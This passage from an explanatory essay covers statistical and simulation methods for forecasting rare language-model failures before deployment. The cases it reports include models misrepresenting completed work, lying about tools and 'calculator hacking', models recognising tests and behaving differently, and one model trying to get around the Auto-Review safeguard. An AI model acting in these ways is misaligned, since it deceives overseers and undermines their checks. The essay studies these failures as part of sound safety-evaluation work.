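A count of nearby texts would depend more on the embedding. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) used such a count to measure how much of a set of human writing lies close to a language model's texts. The percentages differed across three embedding models, but in all 90 combinations of embedding, task and model settings, the model's texts covered less of the human writing than a sample of other people's texts of the same size. Testers can therefore trust a comparison between two test sets of equal size more than either set's coverage score.

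Test prompts can match real use in topic but differ in intent and form. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) sorted benchmark questions and real queries about the climate by all three features. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations. A question about the causes of sea-level rise and a request for a village flood plan could fall into the same topic cluster, although they require different skills.

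Testers can also use the tested model's internal features to measure which concepts a benchmark covers, as Bohacek and colleagues did with ten benchmarks. English football was among the best-covered concepts, and maintaining professional boundaries in role-play was among the worst. The low score for role-play boundaries is plausibly a real gap if people use the chatbot for role-play. But many low scores are harmless, since at most about a third of the features in Llama's list were relevant to any one benchmark. The scores also compare each concept with the average concept in the benchmarks, so they don't show how often users raise it.

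Few language-model benchmarks are random samples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 17.1% chose at least some items at random and 7.0% chose all items at random. Another 12.3% used only data that were easy to obtain. Even the random samples were drawn from tasks defined by the benchmark's developers, which may not match what users ask. The statistical limits for random samples therefore rarely apply when a benchmark score is used to estimate performance in real use.

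### From ten thousand prompts to a billion

Suppose testers have a random sample of 10,000 real prompts, and the model produces no bad output on any of them. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.03%. That would be excellent for many products, but it still allows up to 300,000 bad outputs in a billion uses. To bring the limit down to 100 in a billion, the testers would need about 30 million prompts without a failure.

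A clean result also does little to distinguish between low failure rates. By Kaur's formulas, a model that fails on 0.01% of prompts has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000, and a model that fails half as often has a 61% chance. The safer model is only 1.6 times as likely to produce a clean result, although it would give 50,000 fewer bad outputs per billion.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt safely once and harmfully the next time. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published description of its model Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The published figures show only that the failure rate per response was between 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one such response, and 1.2%, if each produced five.

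### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

This randomness can also be useful. Testers can measure the risk from a prompt that produces a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts, even though a single attempt would almost certainly look safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They use the highest values of p in a small test to forecast how high it will get among many more prompts.

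They convert each p into a score and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line:

score = −ln(−ln p)

ln(share of prompts with a score above s) = a × s + b

The testers fit the line's two parameters, a and b, to the ten highest scores and then extend the line. The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, and is valid for many distributions but not all.

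In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% (10⁻³) and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1% (10⁻²). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by another third at each step:

| Number of prompts | Exponent | Forecast p of the riskiest prompt |
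|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |
| 1 million | −0.59 | 26% |
| 1 billion | −0.18 | 67% |

A small difference in the test results can greatly change the forecast. If the one-in-1,000 value had been 0.2% instead of 1%, the forecast for a billion prompts would have been about 4%.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad output when each prompt gets a single response:

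aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

The number of bad outputs can be high even if no prompt is very risky. If each of a million prompts has a 0.001% chance of producing a bad output, testers should expect ten.

To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This takes much less computation than sampling thousands of answers, but it leaves out answers that give the same information in different words.

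The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the first 72% figure, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Most of those misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was less than two percentage points.

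In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would produce a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

These results are encouraging for a method that uses ten data points, but a developer needs to extrapolate further than the experiments did. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a factor of a million, while the experiments covered at most about a factor of a thousand. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model. Extrapolation can estimate the risk from more prompts of the same kind, but not from kinds of prompts missing from the test.

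### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to users' conversations can draw their test prompts from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took random conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had a new model write the next response, then used another model to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they repeated the count on real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

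For GPT-5.4, the forecast and observed rates included these, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
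| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the observed rates. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. The forecast for lying about tools predicted a threefold rise almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as predicted.

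Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across three of the models. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the assumption that rates had not changed since the previous model. By the researchers' preregistered measure, the forecasts were no better overall than that assumption.

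The method was more useful for predicting large changes. Williams and colleagues compared it with a set of difficult prompts chosen because earlier models had failed on them. In 13 cases where the real rate of some disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the difficult prompts did so seven times. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction.

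Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real system, such as how tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the conversations came from the previous few months, so the study doesn't show how well the method works for an entirely new use. The sample also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

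The forecast and observed rates can match even if both are wrong, because the same model graded both. If that model misses a subtle kind of deception, both rates will be too low.

Checks of real responses can still miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues calculated that checking about 700,000 responses would reveal any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about 0.003% of them, assuming that their audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times. Misbehaviour just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion responses. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results, as testers of a pedestrian detector might do with foggy images.

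Most test sets look like tests, and replaying conversations also helps with this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of examples from each group of ordinary tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that what a model believes a test is measuring can change its behaviour.

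### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't usually see users' conversations with a company's models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting the collectors publish their conversations.

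The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is surprisingly good for data two or three years old. For six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two thirds of the conversations had no more than two user messages, so they contain little that resembles a long task.

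*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) suggests that WildChat's users may be more technically skilled than average, or more eager to hide their identity, but companies keep private the data needed to measure this bias. It also finds that people often edit a prompt and try it again in a new conversation. Among story prompts that were edited versions of an earlier one, 94.2% were in a different conversation from the earlier version. Researchers who treat each conversation as an independent test may therefore count the same person's request several times.

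### Testing long tasks

An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task. Developers can't safely let an untested model repeat a recorded task on live systems, where it might delete data or leak secrets. But if they replay only the recorded inputs, those inputs stop making sense as soon as the new model does something that differs from the recording.

Williams and colleagues tried to solve this by having another language model simulate the result of each tool call. They used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. To make the simulated results realistic, they gave the simulating model the original task record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of a task and asked it to pick the real one. The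 judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

The judge's failure to tell the simulated from the real is good evidence of realism, but only for the paths that the new model took in the simulation. The original record helps most when the new model behaves much like the old one. If the new model tries something the old one never did, the simulating model has less information to work from, and new kinds of failure are most likely to appear in such cases.

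OpenAI has since used this kind of test on a newer model. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks produced about half as many serious warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of cases. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reports safer responses to challenging requests taken from real use. Scores on deliberately difficult requests don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The Codex tasks are closer to a sample of real work, but they come from OpenAI's employees, whose requests and computer systems may differ from its customers'.
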